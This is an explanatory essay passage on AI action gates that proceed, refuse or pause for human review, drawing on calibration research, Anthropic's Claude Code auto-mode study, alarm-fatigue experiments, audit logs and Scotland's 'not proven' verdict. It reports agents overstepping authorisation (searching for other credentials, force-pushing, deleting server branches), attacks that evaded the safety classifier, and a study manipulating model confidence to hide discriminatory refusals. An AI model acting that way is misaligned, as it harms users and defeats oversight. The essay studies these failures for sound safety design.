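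Shah, Bu and colleagues (2022) later showed in *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* that the same problem can occur with numerical predictions, where errors for a minority can grow as a model abstains more. They also proposed training methods to prevent this. Some groups may also have to wait more often. For example, cataracts and small pupils make retinal photographs harder to read, and both are more common in older people. A fair test of a gate would therefore report its error rate and pause rate for each group.

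A threshold may also fail in a new setting, because it carries over only if the probabilities remain calibrated. Moon used TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, to calibrate a confidence threshold applied outside the model. At a required confidence of 75 per cent, this threshold did worse on PopQA, another set of factual questions, than offering the model the reply "I abstain". Derner cites a study in which recalibrating on one domain made calibration worse in about a third of transfers to another.

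Adjusting a gate without new labels can also make it perform worse. One of Derner's variants estimated how common each of the four conditions was from the unlabelled test answers, then changed its probabilities to match. This raised CATWAY's average loss with the new robots from 0.052 to 0.213. The unadjusted gate's low loss isn't strong evidence that it would cope with a harder setting, because the new instructions were easier for the models than the household ones.

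When a gate moves to a new setting, Derner suggests tracking how often people answer its questions by confirming the original instruction unchanged. A rising share would indicate that the gate has become too cautious, as Gemma's vote-only gate did. He hasn't tested this measure as a warning sign in other systems. It also can't detect the opposite failure, because instructions that the gate wrongly executes never reach a reviewer. To find those, somebody has to check a random sample of actions that went ahead without a pause.

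## Can the people who receive the pauses decide them well?

The case for pausing so far depends on a competent reviewer. Derner's penalty of 2 for pausing over an unsafe instruction, for example, implies that the reviewer stops 19 out of 20 such instructions. Hiring enough reviewers keeps the wait short but doesn't make their decisions right. A recent study of programmers' approvals found a success rate far below 19 in 20.

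### One dangerous command among routine ones

By default, Claude Code used to pause and ask the programmer to approve every file write and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people approve 97 per cent of these prompts and that a developer may face dozens or hundreds of them a day.

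The 97 per cent approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve all of those. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

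The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. They blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic compared them with auto mode, in which a classifier (a second AI model) allows or blocks each action. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, and did equally well in long and short sessions.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. A human check behind the classifier would therefore have added little. The classifier missed 116 commands, and testers caught only those six, about 5 per cent. Blocking a command whenever either objected would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

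### How much weight the study can bear

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to justify a change to the product. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. Knowing that they were being evaluated may have had the opposite effect, and it is hard to say which effect was larger. Fatigue may not fully explain the decline over a session, since faster clickers reach their fiftieth prompt sooner and may have been less careful from the start.

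A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent, so the comparison also needs a false-alarm rate. Anthropic doesn't give one for this study, but an earlier test is a rough guide. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that the classifier had blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 actions from the work of the company's employees.

The classifier did less well on dangerous actions in the same test. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had been "overeager", doing something risky that went beyond what the user had authorised, and the classifier missed 17 per cent of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic has since changed the classifier, but real cases may also be harder than the "clearly dangerous" commands in the later study. Even on those commands, as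 the software developer Simon Willison points out, auto mode would have let 11 per cent through.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This supports the main finding only weakly, because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the percentages depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged.

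None of these weaknesses seems large enough to turn 13.6 per cent into the 95 per cent assumed in Derner's costs. The study is good evidence that people approving a stream of similar prompts miss most of the dangerous ones, but much weaker evidence about a department head who receives one deletion request a week.

### What replaced the prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, except where users or administrators had chosen another setting. On 22 October, it announced that it would also make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps.

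The programmer's own rules still apply first, except for allow rules broad enough to let the agent run any code. Actions that only read data go ahead, as do edits to project files, which the programmer can undo. The classifier checks the rest in two stages. A quick first stage leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the first flags.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task, or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the agent is running in an automated script with no user to ask, the program stops.

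Most of the old pauses have therefore become automatic decisions to proceed or refuse, and a refusal works like the "guide" outcome in Strands Agents. A person is now brought in mainly when the agent is stuck, so the number of recent refusals can trigger a pause, however likely the latest action is to be safe.

The limit of three matters because each new attempt gives the agent another chance to get past the classifier. If an agent proposes three different but equally dangerous commands, and each has an independent 11 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is about 30 per cent. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, and Anthropic instructs the agent not to work around a block, but a much higher limit would still be hard to defend.

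The classifier is weakest at judging whether the user has consented to an action, a question the user is well placed to answer. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier took this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite the code's shared history. Asking the user is the surest way to find out what they want in such cases. Anthropic also advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems.

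### How good must a reviewer be?

Derner's losses give a rough idea of how many unsafe actions a reviewer has to catch. As before, proceeding with an unsafe action loses 20, refusing a clear one loses 4, and asking loses 1. Suppose the reviewer approves every clear action and catches a share c of the unsafe ones. Pausing over a clear action then loses 1, and pausing over an unsafe one loses 1 + 20 × (1 − c) on average. The calculation is only illustrative because Derner chose his losses for robots, and nobody has estimated equivalent losses for Claude Code.

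A pause is most likely to be worthwhile when the probability that the action is clear is 5/6, where proceeding and refusing both lose about 3.33 on average. One action in six is then unsafe, so the review prevents an average loss of 20 × c ÷ 6. This exceeds the 1 unit lost by asking only if c is above 0.3.

| Share of unsafe actions caught | Loss from pausing at 5/6 | Probabilities at which pausing is best |
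|---|---|---|
| 95% (Derner's assumption) | 1.17 | 0.40 to 0.95 |
| 89% | 1.37 | 0.52 to 0.94 |
| 50% | 2.67 | 0.79 to 0.90 |
| 30% | 3.33 | None |
| 13.6% | 3.88 | None |
| 5% | 4.17 | None |

With reviewers who catch 13.6 per cent, the gate should never pause. Even the 17 per cent that testers caught early in a session would be too low. At 5 per cent, pausing would break even with proceeding only if every action were unsafe, and refusing would then be far better than either.

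More generally, if asking loses q, the reviewer has to catch more than q/4 + q/20 of the unsafe actions, where 4 is the loss from refusing a clear action and 20 is the loss from executing an unsafe one. Raising the loss from an unsafe action lowers this requirement only slightly. If that loss is 100 instead of 20, the reviewer still has to catch more than 26 per cent, because the gate could refuse instead of asking. A mediocre reviewer is more useful when wrongly refusing also loses a lot. If it loses 20, the requirement falls to 10 per cent, and the testers would meet it.

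Clicking "approve" on a permission prompt takes a second, which is much less trouble than answering a robot's question. If a prompt causes a loss of only 0.1 units, even a reviewer who catches 13.6 per cent makes pausing worthwhile at probabilities between about 0.82 and 0.96. But the delay includes the time before the programmer notices the prompt, which may be an hour if she has left the agent running and gone to lunch. Reading a complicated command carefully also takes more than a second, so designers can't combine the low loss of a reflexive click with the high catch rate of a careful reader.

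A team can measure its own reviewers' catch rate much as Anthropic did, by occasionally showing them a fake dangerous request that does nothing if they approve it. The measured rate is a better input to the loss matrix than a guess.

### Alarms with more than two levels

People respond less to warnings that are usually false. Researchers who study alarms in cockpits and control rooms call this the cry-wolf effect. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed a remedy, the likelihood alarm, which uses more than two levels to show how probable a real problem is. A three-level version might show green for normal, yellow for a possible fault and red for a probable one.

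Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, compared alarms with two, three and four levels. In a simulated chemical plant, 44 students ordered supplies while an automatic system checked 100 containers, 30 of which were faulty. Whenever the system raised an alert, the students had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, and they couldn't inspect it. All three versions of the system had equally good sensors and each raised 68 alerts, so they differed only in how they labelled the alerts.

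| Alarm system | Alert | Times shown | Share that were real | Times people acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three levels | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Three levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Four levels | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |
| Four levels | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| Four levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with three levels than with two, and fewer still with four. The improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs. Judging by the responses in the table, there were about 22 with two levels, 10 with three and 9 with four. Missed faults, which matter more for safety, didn't fall significantly, although with about 15 students in each group a modest difference could have gone undetected.

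Four levels may also have been more than people needed. The students acted on most amber alerts and almost no yellow ones, so they may have treated the four levels as two, "act" and "ignore". Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that a two-level alarm with a better threshold might have done just as well.

The students may have ignored alarms deliberately rather than through inattention. Ignoring a real alarm lost them the same number of points as acting on a false one, so the best response to alarms that were real 43 per cent of the time was to ignore them all. The students still acted on more than half of them. A programmer who approves nearly every prompt may be responding to the odds in a similar way, although for her the two kinds of mistake are far from equally serious.

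An earlier experiment with the same simulation found a similar pattern. People acted on about 70 per cent of alarms from a two-level system, compared with 99 per cent of red alarms and 31 per cent of yellow warnings from a three-level system. The extra level didn't make people respond to more alerts overall, but the alerts they ignored were mostly the ones least likely to be real. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, also let some people check alerts against the raw data. People performed best when they had both the graded alarm and the data. With the two-level alarm, checking improved their decisions about alerts but made them worse at their other task.

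Not every experiment favours graded alarms. In four experiments with a cockpit traffic display, Colcombe found that more false alarms made people worse at tracking and memory tasks, and that adding a third alarm level didn't make up for it.

These results suggest that if reviewers come to see a gate's "pause" as a yellow warning, they may approve most cases, including the unsafe ones. A gate that uses the same label for everything from slight doubts to probable disasters has the same weakness as the two-level alarm.

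### Telling people that the machine abstained

A reviewer may judge a case differently if she knows why she received it. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested this with photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Wind or heat often sets off these cameras, so most of the photographs contain no animals. An AI model looked for animals and left a photograph to people when its score fell in a pause region between two thresholds.

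The researchers gave 198 people 80 photographs each, all of which the model had left undecided. For each photograph, they told people that the model had deferred, which answer it leaned towards, both, or neither. They chose the photographs so that the model's leaning was right for exactly half of them.

People were right 61.9 per cent of the time when they were told only that the model had deferred, and 58.4 per cent when they were told nothing about it. Bondi and colleagues think the message may have made people expect a difficult image and concentrate harder, but they didn't measure how long people looked.

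Showing people the model's leaning lowered their accuracy from an average of 60.2 per cent to 57.8. Seeing only the model's answer raised their accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the model was right, but when it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 8.7 points to 41.9 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

The harm was larger than the benefit because people and the model found the same photographs difficult. People usually agreed with the model already when it was right, so its answer helped them little. On the photographs it got wrong, people judging alone were close to guessing, which made them easier to mislead. They were also more likely to follow the model when they were unsure. Something similar may explain why Anthropic's testers caught so few of the commands that the classifier had missed.

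Bondi and colleagues doubt that their exact results would hold for other data, tasks or levels of expertise. Two experts on the Serengeti photographs also did better when they knew the model had deferred, but the other effects differed somewhat. The 3.5-point difference is also small compared with the effect of the cases' difficulty. On the wider collection that the researchers used to choose the thresholds, individual volunteers were right about 96 per cent of the time. Those were different people looking at much easier photographs, but a gate's designer should still expect a reviewer's general accuracy to overstate how well she will do on the hard cases that a gate sends her.

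### What helps reviewers

Fewer pauses help partly because people stop tolerating them when there are too many. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks turned off. For those users, the realistic alternative to the classifier was no review.

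But the testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, so besides reducing the number of prompts, a system has to make sure that more of the remaining ones involve dangerous actions. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. At the error rates from Anthropic's March test, the classifier's quick first stage would flag about 85 harmless actions in every 1,000. If a person had to review all the flagged actions, only about 1 per cent of her cases would be dangerous. After the second stage, about four harmless actions would still be flagged, and roughly 17 per cent of the flagged cases would be dangerous.

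The second stage's extra filtering also releases some dangerous actions. The first stage alone missed 6.6 per cent of the overeager actions, and the two together missed 17 per cent. To do as well as the second stage, a person in its place would have to stop about 89 per cent of the dangerous actions that reached her.

Some cases deserve a person's attention even if the classifier would allow them. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, who lets Claude work in auto mode but switches back to manual approval when it reviews colleagues' code on his behalf. He reads each review before it goes out.

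Reviewing a whole plan may work better than reviewing its steps one at a time. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Users evidently read the plans, but they may reject them because they prefer another design, so the figure doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step.

There is still good reason to expect some improvement. In one incident Anthropic describes, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). Claude tried to delete branches from the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on his own computer. He could easily spot the misunderstanding in a plan with the line "delete these 14 branches from the server", but it would be harder to spot in the matching command if that arrived as the thirtieth prompt of the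 afternoon.

A plan can't cover problems the agent doesn't foresee. In another incident, Claude ran into a login error partway through a task and started searching for other credentials. No sensible plan would have listed that step. Approval of a plan should therefore cover only the actions in it, and the gate should check anything else as a new request.

Reasons help most when the reviewer can verify them. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey describe access to information about an alarm's validity as a remedy for the cry-wolf effect in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*. Similar information has helped Anthropic's automated reviewer, a classifier. After Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found attacks that got past the classifier, Anthropic gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks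 Anthropic hadn't seen, the classifier then caught about half of those it would have missed before the change, and missed about 2 per cent of those it would have caught.

An agent's own argument for its action is a different kind of reason, and it can lead to worse decisions. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations before the classifier sees an action, so that they can't sway its decision. When Anthropic included those explanations and the output of Claude's tools, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions. The Serengeti experiment suggests that people can be swayed in the same way, particularly when they are unsure. The message about the folder with two outside visitors should therefore link to the access log and leave out the agent's opinion that the folder is probably safe to delete.

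## Does a pause state make decisions more accountable, or hedging easier?

When a deletion destroys another team's work, an explicit state in the log makes it easier to find out who decided on the deletion and why. However, a pause state also gives people who want to avoid blame an acceptable way not to decide.

If a forecaster says a folder is 70 per cent likely to be unused, no single outcome can prove her wrong, because she allowed for both. Only a series of forecasts can show that she is poorly calibrated, and a short series is weak evidence. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 70 per cent to each of ten folders, there is still about a 15 per cent chance that five or fewer will turn out to be unused. With 100 folders, 50 or fewer would be almost impossible.

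Even over a long record, a model can be well calibrated without being able to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. If 98 per cent of requests are safe, a model that returns 0.98 for every request is perfectly calibrated, but it does not help find the other 2 per cent.

A recorded "proceed" commits its author to more than a probability does, because the action ran and nobody can claim afterwards that the number left room for doubt. The record shows who took the risk, but not whether it was worth taking, because even a good gate makes mistakes. Derner's robot proceeds when an instruction is 96 per cent likely to be clear, so about one in 25 such instructions will be unclear. To tell bad luck from a bad decision, an investigator still needs the probability and the losses used to set the threshold.

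### Separating "no" from "not yet" in the log

aioc, a toolkit for AI agents, originally let its gates return only "allow" or "deny". *RFC-0004* (2026), a design document by aioc's maintainers, describes the problems this caused. A request that needed a manager's approval was logged as a denial, so auditors couldn't distinguish it from one the gate had refused outright. Developers had no consistent signal on which to build an approval process, and the agent couldn't tell whether to wait or give up.

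The maintainers added a third outcome, "require_approval". It blocks the action as a denial does, but the log and the message to the agent differ.

The toolkit requests approval only when a working rule requires it. If a rule is missing, crashes or returns something invalid, the toolkit denies the action, so a software fault can't flood reviewers with requests. The drawback is that the log also lists these faults as denials, so an auditor has to read the reason attached to each one to separate them from deliberate refusals. An approval request can have an expiry date, but the toolkit never treats expiry as approval.

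The document doesn't specify who the reviewer is, how the request reaches them or how the action resumes. A log that followed it exactly would show that the gate had requested approval, but not who gave it.

### What a record has to hold

Suppose the gate pauses on the folder with two outside visitors, a reviewer approves the deletion, and a month later the other team discovers that it needed the files. The model may have given a bad probability, the operator may have set a reckless threshold, or the reviewer may have made a mistake. An investigator needs five kinds of entry to find out which. The thresholds below follow from the losses in the original deletion example.

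| Entry | In the case of the folder | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Probability and model version | 0.86, from version 4 of the model | Whether the model's estimates were calibrated |
| Thresholds and the losses behind them | Refuse below 0.17, proceed above 0.996 | Whether the operator accepted too much risk |
| Policy version | Version 12 | Which rules applied that day |
| Reason for the pause | Two outside accounts opened files last month | Whether the gate sent the right question to the right person |
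| Resolution | The other team's lead approved the deletion at 15:40 | Who made the final decision, and when |

Here the gate worked as intended, and the team's lead gave a wrong answer. If the log had recorded only the word "proceed", the investigator might well have blamed the model. Jeffrey proposed a division of labour for scientists. Applied here, it would make the model's developer answerable for the probability and the operator answerable for the threshold, which is possible only if the log records the two separately.

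Existing proposals cover different parts of this list. The aioc record requires a reason and has an optional field for the policy version, but a developer would have to put the probability in a general field for extra data. Chandrasekaran lists the model version, the probabilities, the thresholds, the policy version and the final state. An auditor can use these to replay old decisions or see what a different policy would have decided. His list doesn't include how a person later resolved a TBD.

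In *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions*, Zagarella (2026) proposes a record format to the Internet Engineering Task Force. It includes the risk score and the method that produced it, how much checking the action required, and whether the evidence met that requirement. It can also link the decision to an accountable person. Another field records that the check came before the action, because a company could otherwise write its justification after something went wrong. Somebody could fill in that field falsely, so Zagarella also recommends storage that reveals any later change, which is also the intended purpose of the fingerprints in Ternary Moral Logic's logs.

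The resolution of a pause is the easiest log entry to neglect because it arrives last, often from a different system. Without it, a reader can't tell whether 150 logged pauses were carefully reviewed or expired without anyone looking at them.

### When the pause becomes the hedge

A single pause is as hard to fault as a single 70 per cent forecast, because it looks sensible whether the reviewer then refuses or approves the action. Developers who take the blame for wrong deletions, but not for reviewers' lost time, therefore have a reason to make the pause region too wide.

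The usual way of reporting accuracy can hide this. In a hypothetical comparison, two gates each receive 1,000 requests and get 1 per cent of their decided cases wrong. Each error loses 20 units, each pause loses 1, and reviewers resolve every pause correctly.

| | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases paused | 2% | 40% |
| Cases paused | 20 | 400 |
| Cases decided | 980 | 600 |
| Expected errors | 9.8 | 6 |
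| Loss from errors | 196 | 120 |
| Loss from pauses | 20 | 400 |
| Total loss | 216 | 520 |
| Reported accuracy | 99% | 99% |

Gate B makes fewer errors, but only because it decides fewer cases. Its 380 extra pauses prevent 3.8 errors, or one per 100 pauses, but an error is only as bad as 20 pauses. Even if Gate B made no errors, its pauses would lose 400 units, nearly twice Gate A's total.

The equal accuracy is a warning sign, because a gate that picks out the doubtful cases should get more of the remaining cases right as it pauses more often. If Gate B pauses 20 times as often as Gate A and is no more accurate on the cases it decides, its extra pauses probably fall on cases that are no harder than average.

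The comparison depends on how bad an error is. If each error caused a loss of 200 units, the total loss would be 1,980 for Gate A and 1,600 for Gate B, so a hospital might reasonably prefer Gate B even though an office should reject it. The two totals are equal when an error is 100 times as bad as a pause. A buyer whose losses differ from the seller's therefore can't rely on the seller's total.

A published evaluation should report the coverage, the error rate on decided cases, the number of pauses that ended in each way, including expiry, and how long people waited. It should also give the total loss and the penalties used to calculate it. The error rate should separate wrongful actions from wrongful refusals, since their losses differ so much. With these figures, a buyer can recalculate the total loss using her own penalties.

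### Scores that reward guessing

Other scoring rules give developers the opposite incentive. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 1 per cent chance of being right scores more, on average, than "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that such scoring is one reason language models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some, but could still score it below an answer that contained false statements.

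Their remedy is to state a confidence level, t, in each question and to deduct t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a model has a probability p of being right, its average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

"I don't know" scores zero, and answering scores more than zero on average only when the model's probability of being right, p, is greater than the threshold t. At a t of 75 per cent, a wrong answer loses 3 points by the paper's formula, although the paper states 2. A model that is 80 per cent sure then gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 70 per cent sure loses 0.2. At a t of 90 per cent, a wrong answer loses 9 points. This is Chow's rule in different units, with t equal to 1 − d.

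Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing earns the best score under the usual marking. They argue, but do not prove, that this marking explains why false statements persist after training. They also concede that right, wrong and "I don't know" form a "false trichotomy", because some errors are much worse than others.

Stating the penalty in a question isn't enough either, since the models that Wang and colleagues tested answered almost everything whatever the penalty. The penalty probably has to count during training as well. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a method in which a model gives an answer and its confidence, and the reward combines correctness with a Brier score for the confidence. A simple version would give one point for a right answer and subtract the Brier score. A model with a 30 per cent chance of being right would then average 0.09 points if it reported 30 per cent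 confidence, and −0.27 if it reported 90 per cent. If only correctness counted, it would average 0.3 either way, so training would not reward it for reporting low confidence.

The same incentives affect a team that builds a gate. If its managers count every pause as a failure, the team will build a gate that guesses. If they count only wrong decisions, it will build Gate B. A score that penalises errors and pauses in proportion to the harm they do removes the reason to build either gate. Kalai and colleagues consider such penalties impractical in a public test, because the harm varies between uses. A company with one gate can set them more easily, because it already needs to know the harm to choose the gate's thresholds.

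### Doubt as a cover for refusal

An institution might also pause to disguise a decision it has already made. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that doesn't want customers from a certain group. Because open refusals might attract a regulator's attention, the lender labels these applicants "uncertain" and puts them through a convoluted review whose demands make many of them give up. Few of them receive a refusal, so the lender's refusal figures look harmless.

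Rabanser and colleagues showed that this is technically possible. In tests on several datasets, including one about loans, they lowered a model's confidence for a chosen group while leaving its accuracy almost unchanged, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

Checking the model's calibration exposes the manipulation. If a model reports 60 per cent confidence for a group of applicants but is right about 90 per cent of them, the reported uncertainty isn't genuine. Rabanser and colleagues propose that an auditor run the model on reference cases with known answers and compare its confidence with its accuracy at each confidence level. A cryptographic proof lets the auditor verify that the scores come from the lender's actual model, without revealing how the model works.

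The reference cases have to include enough people from the affected group, and detection became less reliable as the researchers removed such cases. An honest model can also be badly calibrated, so a poor result justifies further investigation but doesn't prove discrimination. The proofs took less than a second per case for the loan model, but more than five minutes for a larger model that analysed photographs of faces.

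This audit examines only the model's confidence, but a lender could hide refusals in other ways. Without changing the model, it could set a higher threshold for the group or tell reviewers to answer the group's applications last. To detect this, a regulator would need to compare how often each group's applications are paused, how long they wait and how they end. The lender's log can provide those figures only if it records how every pause was resolved.

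### Scotland's third verdict

A pause that nobody intends to resolve is effectively a refusal, though it sounds milder. Scottish criminal law had a similar arrangement for about three centuries. Courts could find an accused person guilty, not guilty or "not proven", and the last two were acquittals with the same legal effect.

Nobody designed Scotland's system of three verdicts. According to Chalmers, Leverick and Munro (2022), in *Beyond Doubt*, juries in the seventeenth century began to rule on whether individual facts were "proven" or "not proven", leaving the judge to decide on guilt. A case in 1728 re-established the jury's right to find the accused not guilty, but "not proven" stayed in use. In recent decades, appeal judges discouraged trial judges from explaining the difference between the two verdicts.

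The Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research* tested the effect of the extra verdict. In 2018, researchers showed a filmed rape or assault trial to 64 mock juries (863 jurors in total) and gave them up to 90 minutes to deliberate. Half the juries could choose from all three verdicts, and the other half only from guilty and not guilty.

Of the 32 juries offered three verdicts, 26 acquitted, 24 with not proven and only two with not guilty. Individual jurors were also less likely to favour a guilty verdict when not proven was available. The number of juries that convicted did not differ significantly, but with so few juries the study could have detected only a very large difference.

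An extra verdict with no consequence of its own therefore replaced almost all the not guilty verdicts, and may have drawn some jurors away from guilty too. The researchers had deliberately made the evidence finely balanced, which probably exaggerated the effect. In real trials between 2015 and 2020, about 30 per cent of jury acquittals were not proven.

Because the law gave the not proven verdict no meaning, jurors supplied their own. In the questionnaires, 70 per cent thought it was the right verdict when a jury believed the accused was guilty but the evidence didn't prove it. Other jurors treated it as a compromise that would end an argument, and one asked a researcher whether it meant that the jury was split "half and half". Some in effect mistook this acquittal for a pause, wrongly believing that prosecutors could retry the accused after a not proven verdict but not after a not guilty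 one.

Defenders of the verdict argued that it showed a complainer, the person who reported the crime, that the jury hadn't disbelieved her. Munro spoke to 15 complainers whose cases had ended this way. Many took little comfort from it, and one likened it to scoring 49 per cent on a test with a pass mark of 50. They generally felt a clear acquittal would have been easier to live with, though some acknowledged that they couldn't know. The sample is small, and the three researchers, who had also worked on the jury study, were arguing for abolition.

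The Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict* announced that the verdict would end for new trials from 1 January 2026, under the Scottish Parliament's *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025*. On the same date, the majority needed to convict rose from eight of the 15 jurors to ten. Ministers objected that the not proven verdict had no statutory definition, that people widely misunderstood it and that it could stigmatise the accused.

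The jury study helps to explain why a second change made sense. Jurors were most inclined to convict in 15-person juries that had two verdicts and needed only a simple majority, which is the system Scotland would have had if it had only abolished the third verdict. Removing a gate's pause creates a similar problem, because doubtful cases must then either proceed or be refused, and the designer has to reset the boundary between the two.

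Not everyone accepted the case for reform. Lorimer's *Mock jury research should not be the basis for reform* reports that JUSTICE Scotland, a legal reform group, objected to basing changes on the mock-jury findings. The Law Society of Scotland expressed "significant concerns" in *Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition*, published days before the change. Because both rules changed at once, later conviction rates won't show the effect of removing the not proven verdict alone.

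Juries differ from gates in many ways, but people also write a gate's rules and resolve its pauses. If a pause has the same consequence as a refusal, these people are likely to use it for refusals they would rather not defend, and to disagree about what it means. A designer can check for this by listing the tasks that a pause requires and a refusal doesn't, and who must do them. If there are none, the gate should refuse and record the reason.

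### Who answers for a paused decision?

A real pause gives somebody a task, and that person may then take the blame for a decision she barely controlled. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, protecting the technology's reputation.

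One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators relied on another reading, which misled them into thinking there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed "human error" in a front-page headline. But other people had designed the control room, put up with weeks of trouble from a clogged pipe and cut corners on valve tests.

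Elish also discusses the crash in Tempe, a less clear case. Uber's alert came too late to help the operator, but she had also been looking at her phone. A poor design and an operator's mistake can both be at fault in the same crash.

Reviewers of AI agents can easily end up in the same position. Anthropic's testers, for example, approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. If a company relies on approvals like these and one leads to a disaster, its log will correctly name the reviewer who gave the approval but omit the company's decision to send her so many prompts.

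A fair record would also include what the reviewer saw, how long she had, how many other requests she handled that hour and whether she had the authority to refuse. If she had good information and plenty of time but approved the request without reading it, she is responsible. If she had four seconds and a misleading summary, the people who designed the review are more responsible than she is. When a pause expires unanswered, whoever chose the fallback and the number of reviewers is mainly responsible.

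European law puts some of these duties on the companies. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to design them so that human overseers can understand the system's limits, stay alert to the tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it safely. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

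The Act was originally due to apply these duties from 2 August 2026 to systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. An amendment has since postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for the products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

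Article 14 doesn't generally require a pause before each action. A system that only ever proceeds or refuses could comply if people can monitor, override and stop it. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. The second confirmation is a safeguard only if the second person examines the match instead of relying on the first person's judgment.
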